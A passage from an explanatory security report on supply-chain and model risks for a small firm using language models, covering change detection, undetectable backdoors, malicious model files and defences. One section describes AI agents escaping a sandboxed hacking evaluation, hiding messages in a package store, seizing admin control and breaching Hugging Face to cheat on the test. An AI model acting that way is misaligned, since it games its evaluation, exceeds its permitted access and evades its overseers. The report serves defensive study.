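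Some chips could provide stronger evidence because they can run a program in a protected area and produce a signed statement of exactly which program and weights they loaded. Cai and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model and found that it reduced the server's total output by less than 3% when 64 requests arrived at once. The customer has to trust the chip's maker, and the provider has to offer the service. The statement would reveal that an intruder had replaced the approved weights, but not that the approved weights already contained a backdoor.

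### Checking for changes every hour

Comparing hundreds of full answers is too expensive to do constantly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found a much cheaper method for APIs that reveal log probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over many requests.

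Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights slightly, so its effects can appear even in the response to an unrelated one-letter prompt. In laboratory tests, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices the researchers assumed for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

The test has three weaknesses. Only 23% of the working models on OpenRouter, a large gateway, provided log probabilities when the researchers checked. An attacker could recognise the letter "x" as a test and send that request to the original model. LoRA, a common and cheaper type of fine-tuning, is also much harder to detect. In one small model, a single step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of normal fine-tuning.

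*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without needing log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts produce the same token every time, but these "border inputs" sometimes produce one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of the two tokens appears.

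The method uses several prompts to reduce false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same answer three times in a row in one case out of four, as if the model had changed. The chance of this happening with five such prompts at once is (1/4)^5, or about one in 1,000, so the researchers send each of five prompts three times. They found border inputs for 78% of the 131 commercial services they examined, and estimated that hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 a year for each service.

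If Larkdesk ran one of these tests, it would have a reasonable chance of noticing that an intruder had retrained the model since Larkdesk's first measurement, but it would not know what the intruder had changed.

### Changes that affect only a few requests

An intruder might alter very few answers, for example by adding a refund only when a customer mentions a certain product. Suppose the change affects a share p of requests, and Larkdesk sends n test requests (probes) chosen at random from the same mix as its real ones. Each probe has a probability of 1 − p of missing the change. The probability that at least one probe catches it is therefore:

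1 − (1 − p)^n

This gives the number of probes Larkdesk would need for a 95% chance of catching the change:

| Share of requests affected | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

The number of probes needed is roughly 3 divided by p. Recognising the bad answer may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the probes. At the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues assumed ($3 per million tokens sent and $12 per million received), 30,000 probes with 1,000 tokens in each request and 200 in each answer would cost about $160. But an employee who spent one minute on each answer would need 500 hours to check them all, and the model could change again afterwards.

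The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that Larkdesk recognises every altered answer. If half of those answers looked normal, Larkdesk would need twice as many probes. Anthropic's accidental routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. Fewer than 400 random probes would probably have included an affected request, yet Anthropic's own tests missed the fault.

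The formula doesn't help if the trigger is secret. For example, a string of eight random letters has about 209 billion possibilities, so Larkdesk's normal test requests will practically never contain the right one. For those requests p is effectively zero, and sending more of them won't help.

Larkdesk might still notice side effects. If the intruder retrained the model to add the backdoor, answers to other prompts could change slightly, and one of the hourly tests might detect this. But those tests can't help if the backdoor was already there when Larkdesk took its first measurement. They also can't help if the intruder left the model alone and added a rule to the router that sends any message with the trigger to a different model, because all other answers would stay the same.

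### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A backdoor inside the model can be equally hard to find. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), using digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

In the first method, the attacker adds a hidden signature check to a finished model. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives exactly the same answer as the original model. To find a difference by sending inputs, a tester would have to forge a signature, and with a good signature system, no practical number of attempts would be enough.

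The proof makes three main assumptions: that secure digital signatures exist, that the attacker controls the finished model, and that the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The first is standard, and much of computer security already depends on it. The third holds for Larkdesk, which uses the model through an API. But the provider's engineers can look inside the model and might notice what the attacker added.

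The second method hides a backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof that the backdoor stays hidden applies to much simpler models than the ones behind chatbots, and it assumes that a particular mathematical problem is too hard for computers to solve. It therefore doesn't prove that someone could hide a backdoor in a large language model from its own provider.

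The work is mainly about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but an intruder could easily apply the first idea to a hosted language model. The intruder could put the signature check in the ordinary software around the model. A customer could not find the check through the API, although an engineer who reviewed that software could.

These proofs concern searching for the backdoor before anyone uses it. If an attacker sent a trigger through Larkdesk's support chat, the message and the model's answer would pass through Larkdesk's systems, and an investigator could find them later if Larkdesk kept a log. Larkdesk can also limit what a bad answer can do, even if it never discovers the backdoor.

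### Most alarms have ordinary causes

Providers often change their systems for harmless reasons, and outside tests detect those changes too. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 models at ten providers for various periods over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per model per year. In the later test with border inputs, 8 of 53 models changed within 23 days. Neither method can distinguish new chips from a new model, or an update from an attack.

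Suppose an intruder tampered with one hosted model in a hundred each year, which is probably a large overestimate. If ordinary changes continued at 0.86 per year, only about one alarm in 90 would come from an attack. A small firm would soon stop investigating every alarm as a possible intrusion.

The provider may not help to explain an alarm. The researchers asked some of the companies about the suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Together AI's public list of changes confirmed one of the eight alarms in the later test. The company had started sending requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model with about twice as many parameters.

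Using a fixed version of a model can reduce the number of alarms. The log-probability test found no changes in 19 models at OpenAI, some of which had dated version names. It found two changes across four models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, including one in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes at both companies.

After an alarm, Larkdesk can rerun old tickets whose correct refunds it already knows. If the model still handles them correctly, the cause was probably harmless, though this doesn't rule out a hidden trigger. If the model starts approving refunds that customers aren't owed, Larkdesk should stop relying on it, whatever the cause.

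## Does running an open-weight model oneself avoid the risk?

A builder that worries about its provider can instead run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. Larkdesk could put such a model on servers it controls and send its tickets there instead of to a provider's API. This would change its exposure on all five routes.

| Route | With a hosted model | With a downloaded model |
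|---|---|---|
| Data | The provider and its suppliers see the tickets and may keep copies | The tickets stay on Larkdesk's servers, which Larkdesk has to guard |
| Keys and accounts | A thief can spend Larkdesk's money with its API key | There is no API key for the model, but a thief who enters the servers can use their chips |
| Installed software | The provider's SDK and apps | The program that runs the model, its libraries and any code that comes with the model |
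| The model's answers | The provider, or an intruder there, can change the model at any time | The model stays the same until someone replaces the file, and so do its faults |
| Availability | The provider can suspend the account or retire the model | Nobody can withdraw the file, but Larkdesk's own servers can fail |

Larkdesk would mainly gain privacy and stability from running an open-weight model itself, and it could also check the fingerprint of the weights. But it would have to trust the company that trained the model, the site that distributes it, the file format and the software that runs it.

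### Model files that can run code

Many models come as pickle files, a format in which Python programs save their data. Loading a pickle file runs instructions that rebuild the saved data, and these instructions can call almost any Python function. A malicious file can rebuild the model's weights correctly and also start a program that copies the server's passwords. The model then works as expected, so the engineer who loaded it has no reason to be suspicious.

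Some models also need their own Python code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, has a setting that controls whether such code may run. PyTorch, the software many models run on, has an option that restricts pickle files to plain data. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that few people use these protections because they worry about compatibility. Newer versions of PyTorch restrict pickle files by default, which helps firms that keep it up to date.

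Hugging Face introduced a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file has a short header describing the tables of numbers, followed by the numbers. It has no place for instructions, so loading it can't run code. According to the same study, only 6.6% of models use the format. Every model counts equally in that figure, whether it is famous or an abandoned student project, and Larkdesk would probably find a safetensors version of any major model it wanted.

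However, Safetensors protects only the weights. A model usually comes in a repository, a folder that also holds settings and sometimes scripts. Rankiteo, a site that scores companies' security incidents, lists a 2026 flaw in Hugging Face's software that attackers could exploit through a model's configuration file. The flaw put cloud credentials and other secrets at risk.

Security firms scan model-sharing sites for malicious files. JFrog found 495 malicious models on such sites, with code that could steal credentials or take over a computer, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026*. JFrog also found that 53% of organisations download models directly from public sites. Protect AI flagged about 51,700 models out of more than four million, The Next Web (2026) reports. Its count is much larger because it includes anything "unsafe or suspicious", such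 as a file that could run code, possibly for a legitimate purpose. Neither count is complete, because malicious code can evade scanners, for example by delaying its activity.

Even if the true number of malicious models were several times JFrog's figure, a model picked at random would very rarely be malicious. But people look for particular models, and attackers can imitate those.

In May 2026 someone created a Hugging Face repository, "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", that imitated the page for OpenAI's open-weight model Privacy Filter, "openai/privacy-filter". HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reproduced OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The copy reached first place on the site's trending list within 18 hours, with over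 240,000 downloads and 667 likes, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*. Most of the likes came from automated accounts, and HiddenLayer thought the download count was probably inflated too.

An engineer at Larkdesk who chose the most popular result could easily have picked the fake repository. A safe weights format would not have helped, because the malware was in a separate script that users ran themselves. Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to treat the computer as compromised.

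### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

Two months later, an intruder got into Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The company did not know who had sent them, but five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack. It used ExploitGym, a test that asks a model to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran them in an isolated environment where they could install software packages but not use the internet. OpenAI (2026) says the models got online by exploiting an unknown flaw in the program that supplied the packages. The models then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke in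 to cheat on the test.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents had been leaving messages for each other in the package store since May. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed the package store, and investigators then found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the known flaws and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got online again through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

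On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. The agents then uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and run commands. This was the same basic weakness as in pickle files, except that the victim was the site that distributes the models. OpenAI's report lists what the agents reached by 13 July:

- They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets.
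- They gained administrator-level control in parts of the internal network, less than 13 hours after first running code on a single server.
- They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging.
- They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

In its notice, Hugging Face mentioned only "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, but said it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

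People who download models most need to know whether the agents changed any. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small programs that users host on the site. It made a stronger statement about its own software packages and container images, which it said it had "verified clean". The difference is understandable, because a company can check its own releases against its records more easily than it can check millions of files that other people uploaded.

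The agents did write to the public part of the site, using public dataset repositories to pass commands to servers they controlled and to store stolen data, including an encrypted private archive. They also edited a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but nobody merged or released the change. None of this contradicts Hugging Face's statement, since the agents didn't alter a model that other people relied on. The agents wanted test answers, but a criminal with the same credentials, some of which allowed changes to users' repositories, could have had more interest in replacing a model's files.

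Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It advised all users to replace their access tokens, which let programs log in to the site, and to review recent account activity. If Larkdesk kept a fine-tuned model there, a thief could use a stolen token with upload permission to replace the model with a different one. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

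### What a hash or a signature proves

Larkdesk can use a cryptographic hash to guard against a swapped file. This is the kind of fingerprint a provider can use to check its own weights. A common type turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Larkdesk would record the hash of each file it tested and set its servers to reject any file whose hash doesn't match.

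OpenAI's agents showed during the same tests why requesting software by name is not enough. They tricked OpenAI's package store into saving their own software under a trusted program's name. Any computer that requested the program by name could have received the agents' version, though OpenAI found no sign that any did. A computer that requested the program by its hash would have rejected the substitute.

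A hash doesn't show who made a file. If an intruder replaces both a model and the hash on its download page, a new customer will find that the two match. A digital signature solves this problem unless the intruder has stolen the maker's secret key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced in June 2025. A large model can consist of dozens of files, so the signing tool first computes a hash of each one. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the tool then writes the hashes and file names into a list, which the maker signs. The customer's software computes the hashes again and checks them against the signed list. This also protects the settings and scripts that come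 with the weights.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has also integrated the standard. Larkdesk might still choose an unsigned model, and would then have only the hash to rely on.

Google (2025) describes the purpose of signing as proving that a model "is exactly the model that was created by the developers". The signature is therefore still valid if the developers trained the model on poisoned data that gave it a backdoor, or if their files already contained malicious code when they signed them. The tainted TanStack packages likewise had valid attestations. A hash has the same weakness, because it shows only that today's file matches the one Larkdesk recorded earlier.

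Customers must also check who signed the model. The person behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own key, and software that accepted any valid signature would have approved it.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the attack. It first gave records of the attack to leading hosted models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) notes that the model was Chinese.

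Many firms that want a strong open-weight model make a similar choice. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in an independent comparison, behind six Chinese models. The ranking comes from a report that the Republican chairs of two US House committees published on 20 November 2026.

The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue in their 2026 report that models will be harder to remove because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*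 (Smalley, 2026) describes the report's 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

Cursor is a good example of why such a list would help. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it. An engineer at Larkdesk could have used a Chinese model in Cursor for months without knowing.

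The firms reply that they control how they use these models. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US, and one of them handles about 80,000 messages a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash said that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no contract with one. Airbnb also told reporters that it uses mostly American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. In their July letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairs acknowledge that Chinese models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customisation.

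The risk of sending data to China is the easiest one for a builder to resolve. The committees agree that running a model in the US substantially reduces it. The weights are a file and can't send data to the model's developer by themselves, although a program that gives the model web access could still send data out.

The evidence on dependence is mixed. DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could stop most other uses almost immediately. Firms that build on hosted models face similar work whenever a provider retires a model, and the provider sets the date. A firm that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for later versions.

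The models' behaviour is the most serious concern. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The finding doesn't show that anyone planned this, but ordinary tests could easily miss such a pattern. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That matters to Larkdesk because any shopper can write to its assistant, and one might tell it to refund every order. The figure is for DeepSeek, though, so it doesn't show how the Qwen models Airbnb uses would behave.

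Larkdesk therefore has good reason to test a Chinese model's resistance to such instructions before using it. It should test an American model too, because a hidden backdoor would be just as hard to find in that model.

### The work that moves in house

A provider's engineers patch the servers behind a hosted model and watch them for intruders. If Larkdesk ran its own model, its twelve employees would have to do both. They would also have to replace any of the provider's safety filters they had relied on. They could leave the model's weights unchanged for years, but they would need to update the software around the model whenever someone found a serious flaw, and check after each update that refunds still worked.

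Guarding the servers would be harder. The agents' attack on Hugging Face ran from a Saturday to a Monday. Office hours cover about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an intruder who took 13 hours could easily finish before anyone at Larkdesk came to work. Hugging Face, which has a security team and uses AI to detect intrusions, has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. Larkdesk would have to pay for similar monitoring or accept that it might discover a break-in days later.

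Larkdesk could instead pay a specialised host to run an open-weight model, as Airbnb does. The host would then see the shoppers' messages, and the thefts from Fireworks show that this brings back much of the original risk. But Larkdesk would keep some advantages of an open model. It could compare the host's answers with those from the published weights, and it could move the same model elsewhere if the host had a breach.

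A firm of Larkdesk's size would probably increase its risk of a break-in by running its main model in house, because its servers would be less well guarded than a large provider's. The case for running a model in house is stronger for a firm that already has staff on call at night, or whose data is too sensitive to send to anyone else.

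## Which precautions limit the damage before a breach is known?

A firm that rents its model has to assume that an intruder may already be inside one of its suppliers. Larkdesk's twelve employees can't do everything, so they should start with a waiting period before installing new software, which gives the most protection per hour of work. An engineer can set one up in minutes, and it would have kept out the tainted Mistral and Axios packages.

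### A waiting period for new software

A program that requests a library without naming a version gets the newest one. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), on the March attack on LiteLLM, shows how common this is. The malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute, or some 258,000 in that time, so nearly half of all installations took whatever was newest. (Other accounts put the attack at about 40 minutes. PyPI runs the registry, so its figure is probably the better one.)

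When a minimum release age is set, the package manager (the program that fetches libraries) picks the newest version older than that limit. The table shows how long malicious versions stayed available in 2026. The times for Mistral's npm packages come from CIRCL's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7*, an entry in a security database. The times for LiteLLM in October come from PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

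| Malicious release | Time available |
|---|---|
| Axios on npm, March | A few hours |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx (a library hit in the same campaign) on PyPI, March | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Mistral's SDK on npm, May | 3 hours 8 minutes |
| Mistral's SDK on PyPI, May | About 3 hours |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| LiteLLM's container images, October | 2 hours 34 minutes |

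A 24-hour limit would have kept every one of these packages off Larkdesk's computers, but not the container images, because the setting in a Python or JavaScript package manager doesn't apply to images. During those hours, even the image labelled "main-stable" contained the malware.

A one-day wait is not always enough. In *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 had adopted its waiting period by the end of April 2026, and 64.3% of the general delays they set were seven days. Larkdesk loses little by getting an ordinary update a week late,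 so it should choose seven days too.

Some tools now apply a wait automatically. Dependabot's default is three days, and pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, has defaulted to one day since version 11. Larkdesk has to turn on the wait in pip, the standard installer for Python. PyPI recommends setting it for the whole computer, not just one project, because an engineer who installs a library outside the project's folder would otherwise skip the wait.

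The setting is also worth checking. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that appeared to have a four-day wait but had none, because its configuration contained "default: 4" where Dependabot expected "default-days: 4".

Code editors need a separate setting. VS Code waits two hours before it updates an extension automatically, but extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI skip the wait, and so does anything the user installs by hand. Two hours would have been too short to keep out the tampered Claude Code extension at Cursor, which was available for about 11 hours.

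### Exact versions, with hashes

Larkdesk should also use a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every library in its product, including those that other libraries need. The package manager then installs only files that match. A list of version numbers alone, such as the output of "pip freeze", doesn't give the same protection.

The hash matters because an attacker can sometimes change what a version name points to. In March, thieves reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner. *Dependency cooldowns*, a consultant's guide, treats the Trivy attack as a different kind of case because the attackers overwrote existing versions. A waiting period may not catch this, since an overwritten version still looks old. Dependabot has a related gap for the building blocks of GitHub's pipelines. It counts the waiting period from the date of the code, not the date of release, so code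 written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day limit. For pipelines and container images, Larkdesk should therefore name the exact hash it has tested. OpenAI's signing job lacked this protection when it ran the malicious Axios version.

A lock file prevents unplanned updates, but a planned update can still bring in a malicious version. If an engineer at Larkdesk had refreshed the file while the tainted Mistral SDK was online, the file would have recorded the malicious version and its hash, and later builds would have kept trying to install that version. The waiting period makes planned updates safer.

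### What waiting costs

Both measures delay fixes as well as attacks. In 2026 LiteLLM fixed a serious flaw in the code that checks API keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A firm that reacted to the March attack by returning to the last version before the malicious 1.82.7 and staying there would have avoided the malware but kept the flaw. LiteLLM also argues that AI agents let attackers use a published fix as "an immediate blueprint" for attacking anyone who hasn't installed it, and has started to distribute its most urgent fixes privately first.

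Larkdesk therefore needs an exception for security fixes. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the wait for these by default, and an engineer can tell pip to skip it for one named version. An attacker who controls a package could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix, so the engineer should look for a public advisory that names the flaw before skipping the wait.

Waiting also relies on somebody else finding the malware. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that firms that wait use everyone else as unpaid testers, and that waiting would fail if everybody did it. The evidence is mixed. In March, PyPI received 13 reports from worried users, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload. But an outside researcher exposed the TanStack worm, and automated scanners flagged its packages within minutes. Scanners would still examine new packages if every firm waited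 a week, although Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* points out that they only recognise signs that somebody has written a rule for.

The free-rider essay recommends instead that registries hold every new package for a few days before releasing it, as the Debian project does for its "testing" version of Linux. That would protect people who never change a setting. Larkdesk can't make PyPI do this, so it still benefits from waiting before it installs new packages.

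Patient attackers are harder to stop. Tanaka and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a compression program in which someone planted a backdoor in 2024 after a long campaign to win the maintainer's trust. The tainted versions were available for about five weeks before an engineer found the backdoor by chance, so a seven-day wait would not have helped. Attackers who know that their targets wait a week can also write malware that does nothing for ten days, though they then risk discovery before they have stolen anything.

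### Keeping secrets away from new code

Since some malware will get through, Larkdesk should limit what a tainted library can read. The TanStack worm ran during installation, so if Larkdesk installs its libraries and builds its product on a machine that holds no passwords, malware of that kind will have none to steal.

The Mistral malware ran later, when a program loaded the SDK, and Larkdesk's live servers do need passwords. On those servers, Larkdesk can split its product into two programs. One loads the SDK and calls the model, and has access to nothing else. A much smaller one holds the payment key and the password to the order database, uses very few libraries and accepts only simple requests, such as a refund for a given order. Malware in the SDK could then read tickets as they passed through and request refunds, but it couldn't copy the payment key.

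Larkdesk can also let its servers contact only the few internet addresses they need. The tainted Mistral SDK downloaded its password-stealing program from a numerical address that, judging by Mistral's list of warning signs, no customer had reason to contact. A server restricted to approved addresses would have refused the connection, and the theft would have failed. In March, the LiteLLM malware sent stolen data to a web address imitating LiteLLM's, which such a restriction would also have blocked. An attacker can still send data out through an approved service, so the list of approved addresses should be short.

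### Making a stolen key less useful

A spending limit takes a few minutes to set. With a $500 limit, the Mexican company that received an $82,314 bill would have lost at most $500. If a thief uses up the limit, Larkdesk's assistant stops working, so Larkdesk should also set an alert well below the limit to give an engineer time to act.

Larkdesk should also have separate keys for its live product, its tests and each engineer's coding assistant. If a test key leaks, Larkdesk can cancel it without interrupting any shop, and the usage records show where the leak was. If the provider allows limits for each key or project, the test key should have a very low limit.

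A better approach is to store no key at all. Under workload identity federation, a program proves where it is running and receives a credential that soon expires. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes the exchange, which would work like this for Larkdesk:

1. Larkdesk's cloud company gives the program a signed statement of its identity, valid for a short time.
2. The program sends the statement to OpenAI.
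3. OpenAI checks the signature and compares the details with a rule that Larkdesk wrote in advance, for example that only the live support program may have access.
4. OpenAI returns an access token, which in its example lasts an hour. To continue, the program has to repeat the exchange.

The rule can also limit what the token permits. OpenAI recommends giving each program its own identity and writing rules that require exact matches, because a rule that accepts any project in Larkdesk's GitHub account would also accept an abandoned one.

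The main providers now normally let software sign in with an identity from the platform it runs on, instead of a stored key. OpenAI accepts identities from Amazon's, Microsoft's, Google's and Oracle's clouds, and from GitHub's build pipelines. For Codex, the feature is in beta and available on request. Anthropic made its version generally available on 17 June 2026, according to its announcement, *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). It covers the whole API and Claude Code. Anthropic's *Authentication* recommends it for live products on cloud servers, and recommends stored keys mainly for development, scripts and servers where the customer controls how secrets are kept. For customers who use Anthropic's platform through Amazon, AWS describes keys that expire after 12 hours by default and can be restricted to one workspace. Firms that run models inside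 Google's, Amazon's or Microsoft's own AI services can usually rely on that cloud's identity system.

Short-lived credentials would have helped METR a great deal. With hourly tokens, its attacker would have had to keep going back to the faulty program for new ones, and would have lost access when that program closed, after several days instead of three weeks. Expiry would also have hampered the thieves in the October LiteLLM attack, who tested credentials hours after stealing them.

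A short-lived token does little against malware that is still running, because the malware can request a new one whenever the compromised program can. TanStack's publishing token was also short-lived, but the malware in that attack used it immediately.

OpenAI lets customers require a client certificate with each request, a system called mutual TLS, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it from another computer. Some providers let customers list the internet addresses allowed to connect, which has a similar effect and is simpler to set up. Neither measure helps if the thief is working from Larkdesk's own server.

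### Logins that a fake website can't steal

Many firms try to prevent phishing by training their staff. The best evidence on whether this works comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten fake phishing emails. Employees who clicked on a link saw either an ordinary error page or some kind of training, depending on their group.

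The trained groups fell for later phishing emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, perhaps partly because three-quarters of those who saw the training pages spent a minute or less on them. People who finished an interactive lesson did better afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who had recently completed the hospital's yearly security course did no better than those who had not.

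The email's topic mattered far more than training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

If these rates applied to Larkdesk's twelve employees and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would click on the holiday email would be 1 − (1 − 0.308)^12, or 98.8%. If training lowered the rate by 1.7 percentage points, the chance would still be 98.4%. Larkdesk should therefore plan for somebody to click.

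Passkeys make many of those clicks harmless. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys, one held by the website and the other stays on the employee's phone, laptop or hardware token. The browser uses a passkey only on the website it was created for. If an employee follows a link to a perfect copy of OpenAI's login page, the browser has no passkey for that address, and the employee has no password to type.

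Setting up passkeys for twelve people takes an afternoon. Larkdesk should start with email, because anyone who controls a mailbox can reset other passwords, and then move on to GitHub, its cloud account and its AI providers. Each person needs a second device in case the first gets lost. The firm should also turn off password login where it can, or attackers could use a fake page to collect the password. PyPI, which has required a second login step from package publishers since the start of 2024, also recommends a hardware key because ordinary codes can still be phished.

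A passkey doesn't protect against a malicious attachment or an infostealer that copies session tokens. It would not have stopped Hacktron's researchers either, because they used a fault in OpenAI's login service. Larkdesk can limit that kind of harm by connecting fewer accounts. For example, an engineer who only wants to ask a question in a provider's forum can use an account that isn't linked to the firm's code, files or email.

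A firm needs only one rule for messages that seem to come from a provider: employees don't open links or attachments in security notices. Instead, they type the provider's usual address or use a saved bookmark, and look for the notice there. If Larkdesk's engineer had done this with the fake email about the Mixpanel theft, she would have found OpenAI's real notice and learned that she didn't need to do anything. The rule also works against messages so well written that training wouldn't have helped employees spot them.

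### Limits on what the model can do

None of these measures would help if the provider's model started to return wrong answers. Larkdesk has no reliable way to detect a hidden change in the model, but it can make sure that no answer does much damage. This takes more work, because its engineers have to write and test the code. It is still worth doing early, because the same code protects against a shopper who talks the model into an undeserved refund, which can happen without a breach.

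Larkdesk should check the model's answer as carefully as it would check a form filled in by a stranger. OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models includes "improper output handling", which means using a model's output without checking it properly. It also includes "excessive agency", which means letting the model do more than its task requires, through too many functions, too many permissions or too little human control.

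When the model requests a refund, the small program that holds the payment key can run through these checks:

1. The order belongs to the shopper who wrote the ticket.
2. The shop has not already refunded it, and the amount is no more than the shopper paid.
3. The delivery company's records don't show that the parcel arrived.
4. The amount is below $50, and today's refunds are below a fixed total.

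If any check fails, the ticket goes to a person. None of this needs AI, and no wording in a ticket can change the result. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never refund more than $50", is much weaker, because a clever message or an altered model can override it.

The daily total limits how much can be lost. Suppose Larkdesk allows $2,000 a day across all its customers' shops, and the model goes wrong on a Friday evening. By Monday morning it could have used up four calendar days' limits, so the loss would be at most $8,000. Without a total, someone who knew the trigger for a backdoor could claim $49 on every recent order that passed the other checks.

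The limit also has to suit the normal volume of refunds. If Larkdesk handles 500 tickets a day, with a tenth ending in a refund and a fifth of those refunds above $50, an employee has to approve ten a day and has time to read each one. An employee who had to approve 200 would soon start approving them without reading. The approval screen should show the order and delivery records themselves, since the model's summary could be wrong in the same way as its refund request.

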